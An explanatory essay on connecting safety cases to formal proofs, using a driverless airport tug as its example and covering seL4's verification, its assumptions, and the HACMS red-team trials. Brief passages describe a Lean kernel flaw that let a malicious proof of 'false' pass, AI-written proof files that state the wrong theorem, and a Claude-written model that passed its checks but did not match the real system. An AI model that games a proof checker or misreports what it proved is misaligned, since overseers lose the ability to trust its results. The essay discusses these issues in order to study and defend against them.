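# Connecting AI safety cases to machine-checked proofs

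## What a safety case is and what a machine-checked proof is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways, warships and medical devices. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof whose every step a computer program has verified. In proofs about software, the theorem usually relates a mathematical description of how the program behaves to a mathematical statement of what it must do.

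A safety case is about a physical machine in a real place and almost never establishes its conclusion with certainty, while a proof gives certainty only about the mathematical objects in its theorem. An engineer who uses a theorem as evidence in a safety case therefore has to work out which sentence it supports and what else must be true for the machine to be safe.

### Claims, argument and evidence

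*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a safety case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property that matters. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, reviews and the like. The argument explains why this evidence is enough for that claim. In a large system, the argument has layers. The top claim rests on subclaims, those rest on narrower subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on the evidence. An assurance case has the same structure but can also cover properties other than safety, such as security.

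Unlike older methods, a safety case makes its argument explicit. Most safety standards list the evidence a manufacturer must produce and leave the reasoning unstated. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, but no explicit account of why meeting them is enough. Airliners have an excellent safety record under this approach, but it is less reassuring for a new kind of machine, because the list was based on experience with earlier ones.

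The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. The wider idea owes a lot to a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Accidents then led to laws based on this idea. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and another at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, the European Community began to require safety reports from hazardous plants. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%, though other changes in the industry may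 explain part of the fall.

Early safety cases were prose narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on its safety case realised they had no good way to fit software into this format. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals.

In a widely used definition, UK Defence Standard 00-56 (now numbered 00-056) describes a safety case as a structured argument that draws on evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for the safety of a system in one particular application and environment. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces this definition for Ministry of Defence projects. The 2023 issue of the standard, cited in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking,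 2024), widens "system" to "product, service or system". Because a safety case covers only a particular application and environment, a case for a vehicle on dry concrete supports no conclusion about the same vehicle on ice.

### An airport tug in Goal Structuring Notation

Our example is an imaginary airport tug, a small driverless electric tractor that pulls baggage carts across the apron, the paved area where aircraft park. A camera on the front feeds a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images, not from rules a programmer wrote. Several times a second, the network outputs a steering angle and an estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. A second program, the brake controller, is a few hundred lines of ordinary code that use the distance estimate and the wheel speed to determine whether to brake. To save money, the manufacturer runs both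 programs on one computer.

The top claim of the tug's safety case is that the tug does not hit a stationary obstacle. This does not cover a van reversing into the tug. It is unclear whether it covers the carts hitting an obstacle as they swing out behind the tug on a bend, and someone will have to decide that before anyone can prove the claim.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six kinds of node. Goals hold claims, and solutions refer to items of evidence. A strategy describes the inference from subgoals to the goal above them. Contexts, assumptions and justifications hold background. A fragment of the tug's case needs five nodes:

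- Goal G1, a rectangle: "The tug does not hit a stationary obstacle."
- Strategy S1, a parallelogram: "Argue over each hazard on the hazard list."
- Assumption A1, an oval with the letter A: "The hazard list contains every credible hazard."
- Goal G2, a rectangle: "Late or weak braking does not cause a collision."
- Solution Sn1, a circle: "Brake test report."

Solid arrows, meaning "supported by", run from G1 to S1, S1 to G2, and G2 to Sn1. A hollow arrow, meaning "in context of", runs from S1 to A1. The full diagram would have another subgoal under S1 for each remaining hazard on the list.

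An argument drawn this way can still be a bad one, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out in the standard itself. The arrows record what the author asserts, and the reader has to judge whether the assertion holds. In practice that judgement can be poor. Inge and colleagues describe safety cases that outside consultants add to a finished product with little access to the design, and long reports about minor equipment that poses little hazard. They also repeat an older criticism that people who write and read safety cases tend towards confirmation bias, assuming the top goal is true and looking for support.

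### Deductive and inductive steps

Each step in such an argument has the form "p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ, therefore c". In a deductive step the premises guarantee the conclusion, so that anyone who accepts them all must accept it too. In an inductive step the premises only make the conclusion likely. (Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a deductive method.)

The step from Sn1 to G2 is inductive. Even if the test report covers 200 stops, all within the required distance, the next stop could exceed that distance because the brake pads have worn or the concrete is wet. More tests under more conditions strengthen the step but cannot make it deductive.

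The step from the hazard subgoals to G1 looks more like logic. Let I be the set of hazards on the team's list and H the set of all hazards. The subgoals together establish that the team has handled every hazard in I, but G1 requires the team to have handled every hazard in H. The conclusion follows only if H is contained in I, that is, if the list is complete. Suppose the list contains weak brakes, late distance readings and obstacles that the network fails to report, and the team has dealt with all of them. A worker then switches the tug off on a slight slope, and it rolls into a parked truck. Nobody had thought about a tug with its computer off, so the top claim is false even though every premise about the listed hazards is true.

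Assumption A1 is meant to close this gap. If we treat A1 as a premise and read "credible" broadly enough, the step becomes deductive, but the doubt is now about whether A1 is true. A1 is hard to support because nobody has a copy of H to compare with the list. A team can make completeness more likely by using a systematic method of hazard analysis, studying accidents with similar vehicles and bringing in outside reviewers. GSN does not require any of this. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the author need not offer any evidence for the premise on which the tug's case most depends.

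Rushby proposes confining the doubt to the steps that go from evidence to a claim. He separates these from the steps that go from claims to a higher claim, which must be deductive. Reviewers weigh the evidence for a claim and, if it passes some threshold, treat the claim as settled. He wants the steps between claims to be deductive because that gives human reviewers a definite question to answer, whereas an inductive step tempts authors to add extra support "just in case". Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. Under his scheme, the completeness of the hazard list would become a separate claim supported by evidence, which seems a clear improvement on marking it as an assumption with an oval and the letter A.

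Reviewers also need to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, the tug on the slope is a defeater for the step from the subgoals to G1. Rushby compares defeaters of an argument to hazards of a system. Looking for defeaters at every step gives a reviewer at least some protection against confirmation bias.

### Specification, formal model and refinement

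Testing can miss bugs even when it runs every line of a program. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates this with one line of C code, where x, y and z are integers: `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`. Two tests, x=4 with y=2 and x=8 with y=16, execute every line and take every branch. The code still divides by zero when x=0 and y=−1, and again when x=−1 and y=0. Less obviously, it also fails when x is the most negative integer the machine can hold and y is −1, because the quotient is too large to store. Formal verification means proving properties of a program for all possible inputs.

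Such a proof needs a specification, which is a statement in formal logic of what the system must or must not do, and a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system or its surroundings. For the tug, suppose it rolls in a straight line at a steady speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. Let a be the deceleration that the brakes guarantee. Let t be the longest time that can pass between the last reading at which the path was still clear and the moment the brakes take hold. The tug covers at most vt before it starts to slow down and v²/(2a) while it slows down. So the specification of the brake controller can be:

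brake whenever d ≤ vt + v²/(2a).

At v = 4 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², the right-hand side is 2 m + 4 m = 6 m. From these definitions, we can prove that a tug stops before it reaches the obstacle if it obeys the rule and starts with more than that distance ahead of it. But the model has no bends, so the theorem does not apply to a tug that rounds a corner and finds an obstacle three metres ahead.

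The specification is a formula, while the controller is code that works in whole millimetres. Refinement connects the two. A detailed model refines an abstract one if the abstract model allows every behaviour of the detailed one. The braking rule allows the controller to brake or coast when the obstacle is far away, so a program that rounds the stopping distance up and brakes slightly early refines the rule. A program that rounds it down does not, because it sometimes coasts when the rule requires braking. A program that always brakes, so that the tug never moves, also refines the rule, because the rule doesn't require the tug to move.

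*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual way to prove refinement, called forward simulation. The prover defines a relation R between the states of the detailed model and those of the abstract model. The prover then shows that, whenever R links two states, each step the detailed model can take has a matching step in the abstract model, and R links the resulting states. If R also links the initial states, it holds after every step, and the detailed model can never do anything the abstract one forbids. If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, so an engineer can get from a short formula to real code through intermediate models, one proof at a time.

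### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Proofs about real programs are too long and tedious for people to check by eye. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, is software in which people write proofs that the computer checks. Proof assistants are large programs and surely have bugs, so their designers put the checking into a small core called the kernel (not an operating system kernel). *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways of doing this.

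In the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised for the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the logic's axioms and inference rules can produce values of that type. The rest of the assistant can fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The de Bruijn criterion requires the assistant to store the whole low-level proof, so that a sceptic can recheck it with a small program of their own. These stored proofs can take up an enormous amount of memory. Rocq meets this criterion. Its users build proofs with automated helpers called tactics, which produce a "proof term" that the kernel checks. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it.

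Under this arrangement, nobody needs to trust the author of a proof, and the author can be a machine. The blog kirancodes describes lean-zip, an implementation of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved in Lean on their own.

Everyone has to trust the kernel, and kernels have had bugs. According to Carneiro, the designers of Lean wanted a simpler kernel partly because errors were periodically reported in Rocq's, and from the start they advertised independent checkers as a further safeguard. On 28 July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The independent checker nanoda did not share the flaw, but it had an unrelated one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the problem in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest author would be very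 unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but it is a real concern for anyone who accepts proofs from a source with a motive to cheat.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean, including the checker, the formal models and the specification. The checker is probably the part that engineers need to worry about least. Paulson's first remaining doubt is whether the definitions and theorem statements are formulated correctly, since if they are wrong "the proofs mean nothing". He considers this danger greater for real-world problems than for mathematics, where the definitions are mostly given. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the largest proofs of this type, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Similarly, Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators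 had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements that the software carried out, but none to faulty software.

### Which parts of the tug's claim a proof could support

Quite a few things have to go right for a tug to stop for a parked truck, and a proof can help more with some of them than with others.

The stopping rule is mathematical, so a proof can show that it is sufficient within the model. Showing that the controller's code follows the rule requires a refinement proof, which is a realistic aim for a few hundred lines of code.

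The neural network's program shares a computer with the controller, so the operating system must stop it from overwriting the controller's memory or making the controller run late. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, uses the term trusted computing base for the part of a system that must work correctly for the whole to be secure. (The term covers running code, whereas the trusted base of a proof also includes models and specifications.) The Linux kernel would add about 20 million lines of code to the tug's trusted computing base. A microkernel, which keeps as little code as possible in the processor's privileged mode, would add about ten thousand, and seL4 shows that a proof about a kernel of this size is possible.

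The deceleration a depends on the physical properties of the rubber, brake pads and concrete. In the theorem it is a proof assumption, a condition that the proof uses but does not establish, so evidence for it has to come from measurements such as the brake tests in Sn1. The completeness of the hazard list is also a proof assumption, but no measurement would settle whether the list is complete.

The theorem's remaining assumption is that d, the distance estimate the controller gets from the neural network, is never larger than the true distance to the nearest obstacle. To prove this, somebody would first have to write a specification for the network that states in logic, as a condition on the pixel values of a camera image, when the image shows an obstacle and how far away it is. The brake controller's specification took one line, but nobody knows how to write one for the network.

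## What the seL4 proofs establish and what they assume

The tug's safety case relies on the operating-system kernel to keep the neural network's program from interfering with the brake controller. The kernel with the most extensive proof is seL4. Its developers, then at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, finished the first full proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. They and others have been extending it since. The kernel now runs in military systems and, as Heiser reported in March 2026, in electric cars made by NIO.

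### Microkernels and capabilities

Code in the processor's privileged mode can reach all memory and every device, so a single bug there can damage any part of the system. A microkernel therefore runs file systems, network code and device drivers as ordinary programs outside that mode. seL4 provides little beyond threads, address spaces (the memory each program can see), message passing between programs and interrupt delivery.

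Programs on seL4 access kernel objects, such as pages of memory, threads and message channels, through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one of these objects together with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own memory, so a program can use the ones it holds but cannot forge new ones. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that five of the kernel's six system calls required a capability at that time, and the sixth only let a thread give up the processor.

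In the tug, the designers would give the brake controller capabilities to its own memory, the wheel-speed sensor and the brakes, plus the right to receive messages on one channel. The network's program would get capabilities to its own memory and the camera, plus the right to send on that channel. Because the network's program has no capability to the controller's memory, it can't even request that the kernel change that memory. It also can't exhaust the kernel's memory by creating thousands of threads, because a program that creates a thread has to supply the memory for the kernel's records from its own share.

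### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof relates four descriptions of the kernel, from the most abstract to the code that runs.

The abstract specification (A) defines what each system call does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel choose any ready thread to run next. In 2009 this specification was 4,900 lines of Isabelle. The executable specification (E) adds the data structures and algorithms, such as queues of waiting threads in order of priority. The developers wrote it as a Haskell prototype, and a tool translated the prototype into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. They then wrote the C code (C) by hand so that the kernel would run fast. The last description (B) is the compiled binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes.

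Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that E refines A and that C refines E, so C refines A. Both proofs use forward simulation, which means showing that every step of the more detailed description has a matching step in the more abstract one.

To choose the next thread, the executable specification (E) takes the first thread from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. The abstract specification (A) may pick any ready thread, so it has a matching step that picks the same one. This argument fails if the queue contains a leftover pointer to a deleted thread, because E would then try to run something that A does not allow. The provers therefore need to show that each queue entry points to a real thread before and after every kernel operation, which makes this statement an invariant. They have to prove it even for operations unrelated to scheduling, because any stray write to memory could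 corrupt a queue. The 2009 proof has over 150 invariants, which took up 80% of the effort of the first refinement step. Matching the steps took the other 20%.

Refinement lets people prove a property of the short description and apply it to the long one. Suppose no behaviour of A changes a certain page of memory. Every behaviour of C corresponds to a behaviour of A, so C never changes that page either, and nobody needs to check the C code again. User programs are modelled the same way at every level. They can do anything to the memory they can reach and call the kernel with any arguments, so the theorems cover malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

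The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. The researchers later built tools to check the compiler's output, rather than verify the compiler itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines. These tools compare the binary, interpreted by a formal model of the Arm instruction set, with the meaning that the earlier proof gives to the C code. They show that the binary refines the C code, and therefore the abstract specification, but the result is not a single Isabelle theorem because the tools rely partly on automatic solvers outside Isabelle. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit Arm (Armv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

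### Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness is the refinement theorem itself:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A).

Functional correctness implies that the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or overflows a buffer, and that it always returns from a system call. The specification A could still describe an insecure kernel. If A let every program write to all of memory, a kernel that allowed this would be functionally correct. The researchers therefore went on to prove security properties of A.

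Integrity means that a component can change only what the access policy lets it change. Let p be the running component, x a piece of the system's state, and s and s′ the states before and after a step. Then:

if the policy gives p no authority to modify x, then x(s′) = x(s).

This would be of little use if p could acquire new authority later. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that no component ever gains more authority than the policy allows. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the example of a component that holds only the right to send messages to another. Outside its own state, it can change only the receiver's message buffer and thread state. The tug's network would have the same limited access to the brake controller.

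Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn what it has no permission to learn. Here the theorem compares two runs. Write s ~q t if component q can see no difference between states s and t, which might differ, for example, in an encryption key that another component p holds. If p has no permitted channel to q, then:

if s ~q t, and p steps from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ~q t′.

The key's value does not affect what q can observe, whatever p does with the key. The full theorem also covers steps by q itself and by components that may communicate with q.

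Ordinary refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1. An implementation that returns one bit of a secret key is a valid refinement, since the result is always 0 or 1, but it leaks that bit. For refinement to preserve confidentiality, the specification must not leave open any choice whose result an unauthorised component can observe.

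The integrity and confidentiality theorems both depend on how the system is set up. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. The tug's safety case depends mainly on integrity, but it also requires the controller to get its processor time on schedule, which neither theorem covers.

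### What the proof cost and what it found

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Heiser now puts the total at well over a million, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years on designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. They estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years the second time, proof included, or about twice as much work as an ordinary kernel with no assurance. They also compared the cost with that of certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for product security. At an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, certification at one of its highest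 levels would cost $87 million. Heiser (2009) put the cost of the seL4 verification at $6 million. The comparison comes from the kernel's own developers and relies on a rule of thumb, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were quite far off.

Before the C proof started in earnest, internal projects and work on a second version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update. In one case the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing a value with zero, but the Arm hardware uses 255 to mean "no interrupt". Many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

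The earlier refinement step, from A to E, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, so the specification had roughly as many bugs as the code. The proof exposed these bugs because they conflicted with an invariant or with the level below, so it would have missed a mistake that was consistent at every level.

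A manufacturer also has to update the proof when it changes the kernel. Adding a system call that combined a few existing ones took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. A new kind of capability changed less than 5% of the code but broke many existing invariants, and repairing the proof took one person about a year. These figures predate capable AI systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, so the labour of proof is probably becoming a much smaller obstacle, though the proofs still depend on assumptions.

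### The proof assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the theorems depend. In each case, it is fairly easy to see what could happen if the assumption were false:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. If they restored the wrong register values, a program could resume with another program's data.
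- Hardware: the processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the record of a program's capabilities, the program may gain access that the kernel never granted.
- Caches and address translation: the kernel manages these correctly, and managing them has no effect on its own behaviour. If it left an old address translation in place, a program could go on using a page of memory after losing the right to it.
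- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a valid initial state. A simulation proof shows that each step preserves the invariants, so if they are false at the start, it gives no reason to think they will ever be true.
- The kernel's own use of virtual memory: the developers proved the conditions that they believe are sufficient for its memory accesses to behave normally. Isabelle does not check that they thought of every condition, and one they missed could let the kernel read or write the wrong place.
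- Direct memory access (DMA): no device writes to memory on its own, or any that does so behaves itself. A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel.
- Information channels: the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption. If it is false, secrets can leak through the missing channels.

The proofs also assume that the compiler is correct wherever nobody has checked the binary. They depend on the logic being consistent and on Isabelle checking the proofs correctly, but the seL4 Foundation considers the physical and low-level assumptions much more likely to cause problems.

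DMA would probably be the most serious of these for the tug. Cameras often write images straight into memory, because copying them through the processor is slow. If the network's program controls the camera's driver, a bug could direct an image into the brake controller's memory without the kernel checking a capability. Many chips have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes it into account. The manufacturer would have to verify the driver or find other evidence that the camera writes only where it should.

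The kernel's defect record also suggests that reviewers should concentrate on the assumptions. The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the unproved code in verified configurations. This is the developers' own account, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone can look for a counterexample.

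The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one such defect. A program on Armv7 could use an outdated capability to request a cache operation on a page that was no longer mapped, and so possibly crash the kernel. Armv7 has the most complete set of proofs of any architecture, but those proofs had assumed that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour. The developers later audited more of the code outside the proofs. The audit covered issues that Anthropic had reported, and the developers released the fixes in version 17.0.0.

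### Timing channels, Spectre and Meltdown

The seL4 Foundation says that the assumption about information channels is false. The proofs' hardware model includes registers and memory but not how long instructions take, so it omits communication through timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. If a program's activity depends on a secret, different secrets leave different data in the cache, and another program can detect the difference by timing its own memory accesses.

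In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that made such leaks far more damaging. Fast processors execute instructions before determining whether the program should reach them. If it should not, they undo the changes to registers and memory but not to the cache. In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory. The processor blocks the read, but on affected chips it has already used the byte to load one of 256 locations into the cache. The attacker times a read from each location, and the fast one reveals the byte. In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor's prediction of which way a program will branch, so that the victim program briefly executes a read it should not reach. That read also leaves a trace in the cache.

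Neither attack writes to the victim's memory, so neither violates integrity. Functional correctness also holds, because the registers and memory end up as the model predicts. The confidentiality theorem remains true of the model, but the relation s ~q t compares only what q can observe in the model, and a real program with a clock can observe more. Two states may therefore satisfy s ~q t in the proof even though q can tell them apart on the chip.

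In Rowhammer, by contrast, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This breaks the assumption that the hardware works, and integrity can fail because a program can change memory that it has no right to write. Rowhammer is therefore more worrying than Meltdown for the tug, since a corrupted distance reading might cause a collision and a leaked one does not.

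Time protection is meant to prevent cache leaks by having the kernel clear or divide up the shared hardware when it switches between domains. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards verifying this. For now, a safety or security case that depends on secrecy needs separate evidence about timing.

### The state of the proofs in 2026

The seL4 proofs apply to particular configurations. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not automatically get a verified kernel. The table gives the best result available for each architecture in late 2026.

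| Architecture | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, confidentiality since August 2026 | Not proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, with mixed-criticality support since June 2026 | Proved without mixed-criticality support | Proved without mixed-criticality support |
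| 64-bit Intel | Proved, except for the fast path | Not proved | Not proved |

The fast path is a hand-optimised route through the kernel for common messages. Even on one architecture, what has been proved depends on the configuration. On Armv7, the security theorems don't cover hypervisor mode, in which the kernel can host a complete guest operating system such as Linux. A manufacturer that ran the tug's neural network in a Linux guest on an Armv7 chip could rely only on the proof of functional correctness.

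On 21 August, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification effort, reported that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete. The integrity proof was finished in 2025, after the functional correctness proof, so seL4's C code now has the full set of security proofs on that architecture.

On 29 June the company announced the functional-correctness proof of the mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V, in which the kernel can give each task a strict budget of processor time. Heiser's example is a network driver limited to 2 microseconds in every 10. The tug needs such budgets because a neural network that used too much processor time would increase t, the delay in the braking rule. The proof establishes that the kernel implements budgets as specified. Showing that the brake controller meets its deadline also requires suitable budgets, an upper limit on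 the controller's running time, and a limit on how long the kernel's own operations take. Researchers have recently re-established limits for the kernel's operations on open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

Proofcraft also built and verified a more flexible domain scheduler, which became available with seL4 15.0.0 on 31 March. Until then, confidentiality required a single fixed schedule compiled into the kernel. Now a running system can load schedules and switch between them, for example using long time slices while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

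The proofs still have several gaps. The mixed-criticality proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress. All the proofs apply to a single processor core, although most chips that could run a camera's neural network have more than one. Work is under way on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The proofs also don't cover boot code, IOMMUs, timing channels or virtualisation on Intel processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports a bug in the Intel virtualisation code that could crash the kernel and had been present since version 4.0.0.

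### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers, known as the Red Team, easily compromised the original versions of both aircraft and took less than an hour to break into the helicopter.

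The defenders then rebuilt the software. Each aircraft had a flight computer that controlled flight and a mission computer that handled communications and the camera. On the mission computer, they put the camera's software inside a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4 and ran the programs that decrypted and checked commands in separate components. They rewrote much of the critical code in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. Its flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. The team accepted VxWorks there because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

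The Red Team had far more help than most real attackers would have. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, they had the documentation and source code and took part in design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that they had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When their attacks from outside failed, the defenders let them into the camera's partition, where they could run their own code with full administrator rights. They could not break out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

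DARPA repeated the test in flight, with two test pilots on board. One attack used an infected USB device, and another came from compromised camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route. Both failed. In its final report, the Red Team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the formally verified components, and judged the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack".

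This is good evidence that isolation works on a real machine, particularly because the attackers started inside the system. It is weaker evidence about seL4 alone, since the defenders also added authentication and rewrote vulnerable code. The trial was also limited because the defenders excluded radio jamming and assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate. DARPA overstates the result when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their theorems and the security analysis of the whole system was still informal, and the kernel's guarantee depended on the usual assumptions about hardware.

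### Why the applications can still be wrong

The kernel proof makes no assumptions about how user programs behave, so it holds against attackers but does not establish that a program does its job. Suppose the tug is 5 metres from a parked truck and approaching it at 4 m/s, but the neural network outputs a distance of 40 metres. seL4 delivers the number intact. The brake controller compares it with the stopping distance of 6 metres, correctly applies its rule and does not brake. The tug hits the truck even though every theorem about the kernel and the controller still holds.

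The same problem existed on the helicopter. An attacker in the camera's partition could not alter the mission software but could still send it false data, so the mission software had to check whatever it received.

The designers can also set up the system wrongly. A real system may have tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. If one of them accidentally gives the network program write access to the controller's memory, the kernel will correctly allow the write. To reduce this risk, developers can describe the intended access rights in a formal language called capDL, and a program then creates them at start-up. On Armv7, a proof shows that the result matches the description. Someone still has to judge whether the description is right for a tug.

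If the system is set up correctly and the assumptions hold, the network can influence the brake controller's data only through the messages it sends. Reviewers can then ignore the many other ways a bug in the network's program could corrupt the controller, and focus on whether the distances in those messages are correct.

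## How a correct proof can fail to describe the real system

The tug can hit a parked truck without contradicting any theorem, because the theorems cover less than the people relying on them wanted. A correct proof can fail to describe the real system in three ways: the specification may not capture what people intended, the formal model may not match the machine, or the theorem as people state it may differ from the one the computer checked. Different evidence helps with each problem, so a safety case has to address them separately.

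### Three gaps

The specification gap is the difference between what people want from a program and what its specification requires. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list and requires only that the output y be in order:

y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ.

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof of this in a line or two. The programmer also wanted the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, but forgot to specify this. With this condition added, the specification fully determines the output for a list of numbers. For a list of passengers sorted by surname, it still allows two people called Smith to come out in either order, though an airline might want the one who booked first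 to stay first.

The model gap is the difference between the formal model and the real system. The braking theorem uses a deceleration a, which a real tug on wet concrete may not reach. The gap also includes the seL4 assumptions about caches and DMA, and mistakes in translating a program into logic. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database that runs on several servers at once and keeps them consistent with a protocol called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

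The checking gap is the difference between the theorem people believe a computer has checked and the one it actually checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, some with machine-checked files. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 files did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

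A file can also state the right theorem but depend on more software than its readers expect. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) settles the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3x3 matrices over the field with two elements. The Lean proof uses `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without a kernel check. Anyone who relies on the theorem must therefore trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, does not accept proofs that use this command.

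The checking gap is usually the easiest to narrow, because other people can rerun the check with other software. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally had 17.4 million lines, and a later edition has 112,827. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) describes running several independent checkers on the shorter edition, which took less than four hours on a workstation. The other two gaps can't be checked this way, because what people want and how a machine behaves aren't written in a file that a checker can read.

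### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

In the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether the model gap makes program verification impossible. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had called programming an exact science, in which pure deduction from the text of a program could in principle establish every consequence of running it. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer replied that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. We can set out his argument like this:

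1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee by mathematical means how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects.
3. An algorithm is an abstract object, but a program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
4. People learn about physical systems from experience, which never gives certainty.
5. Therefore a proof can verify an algorithm but cannot guarantee how a program will perform.

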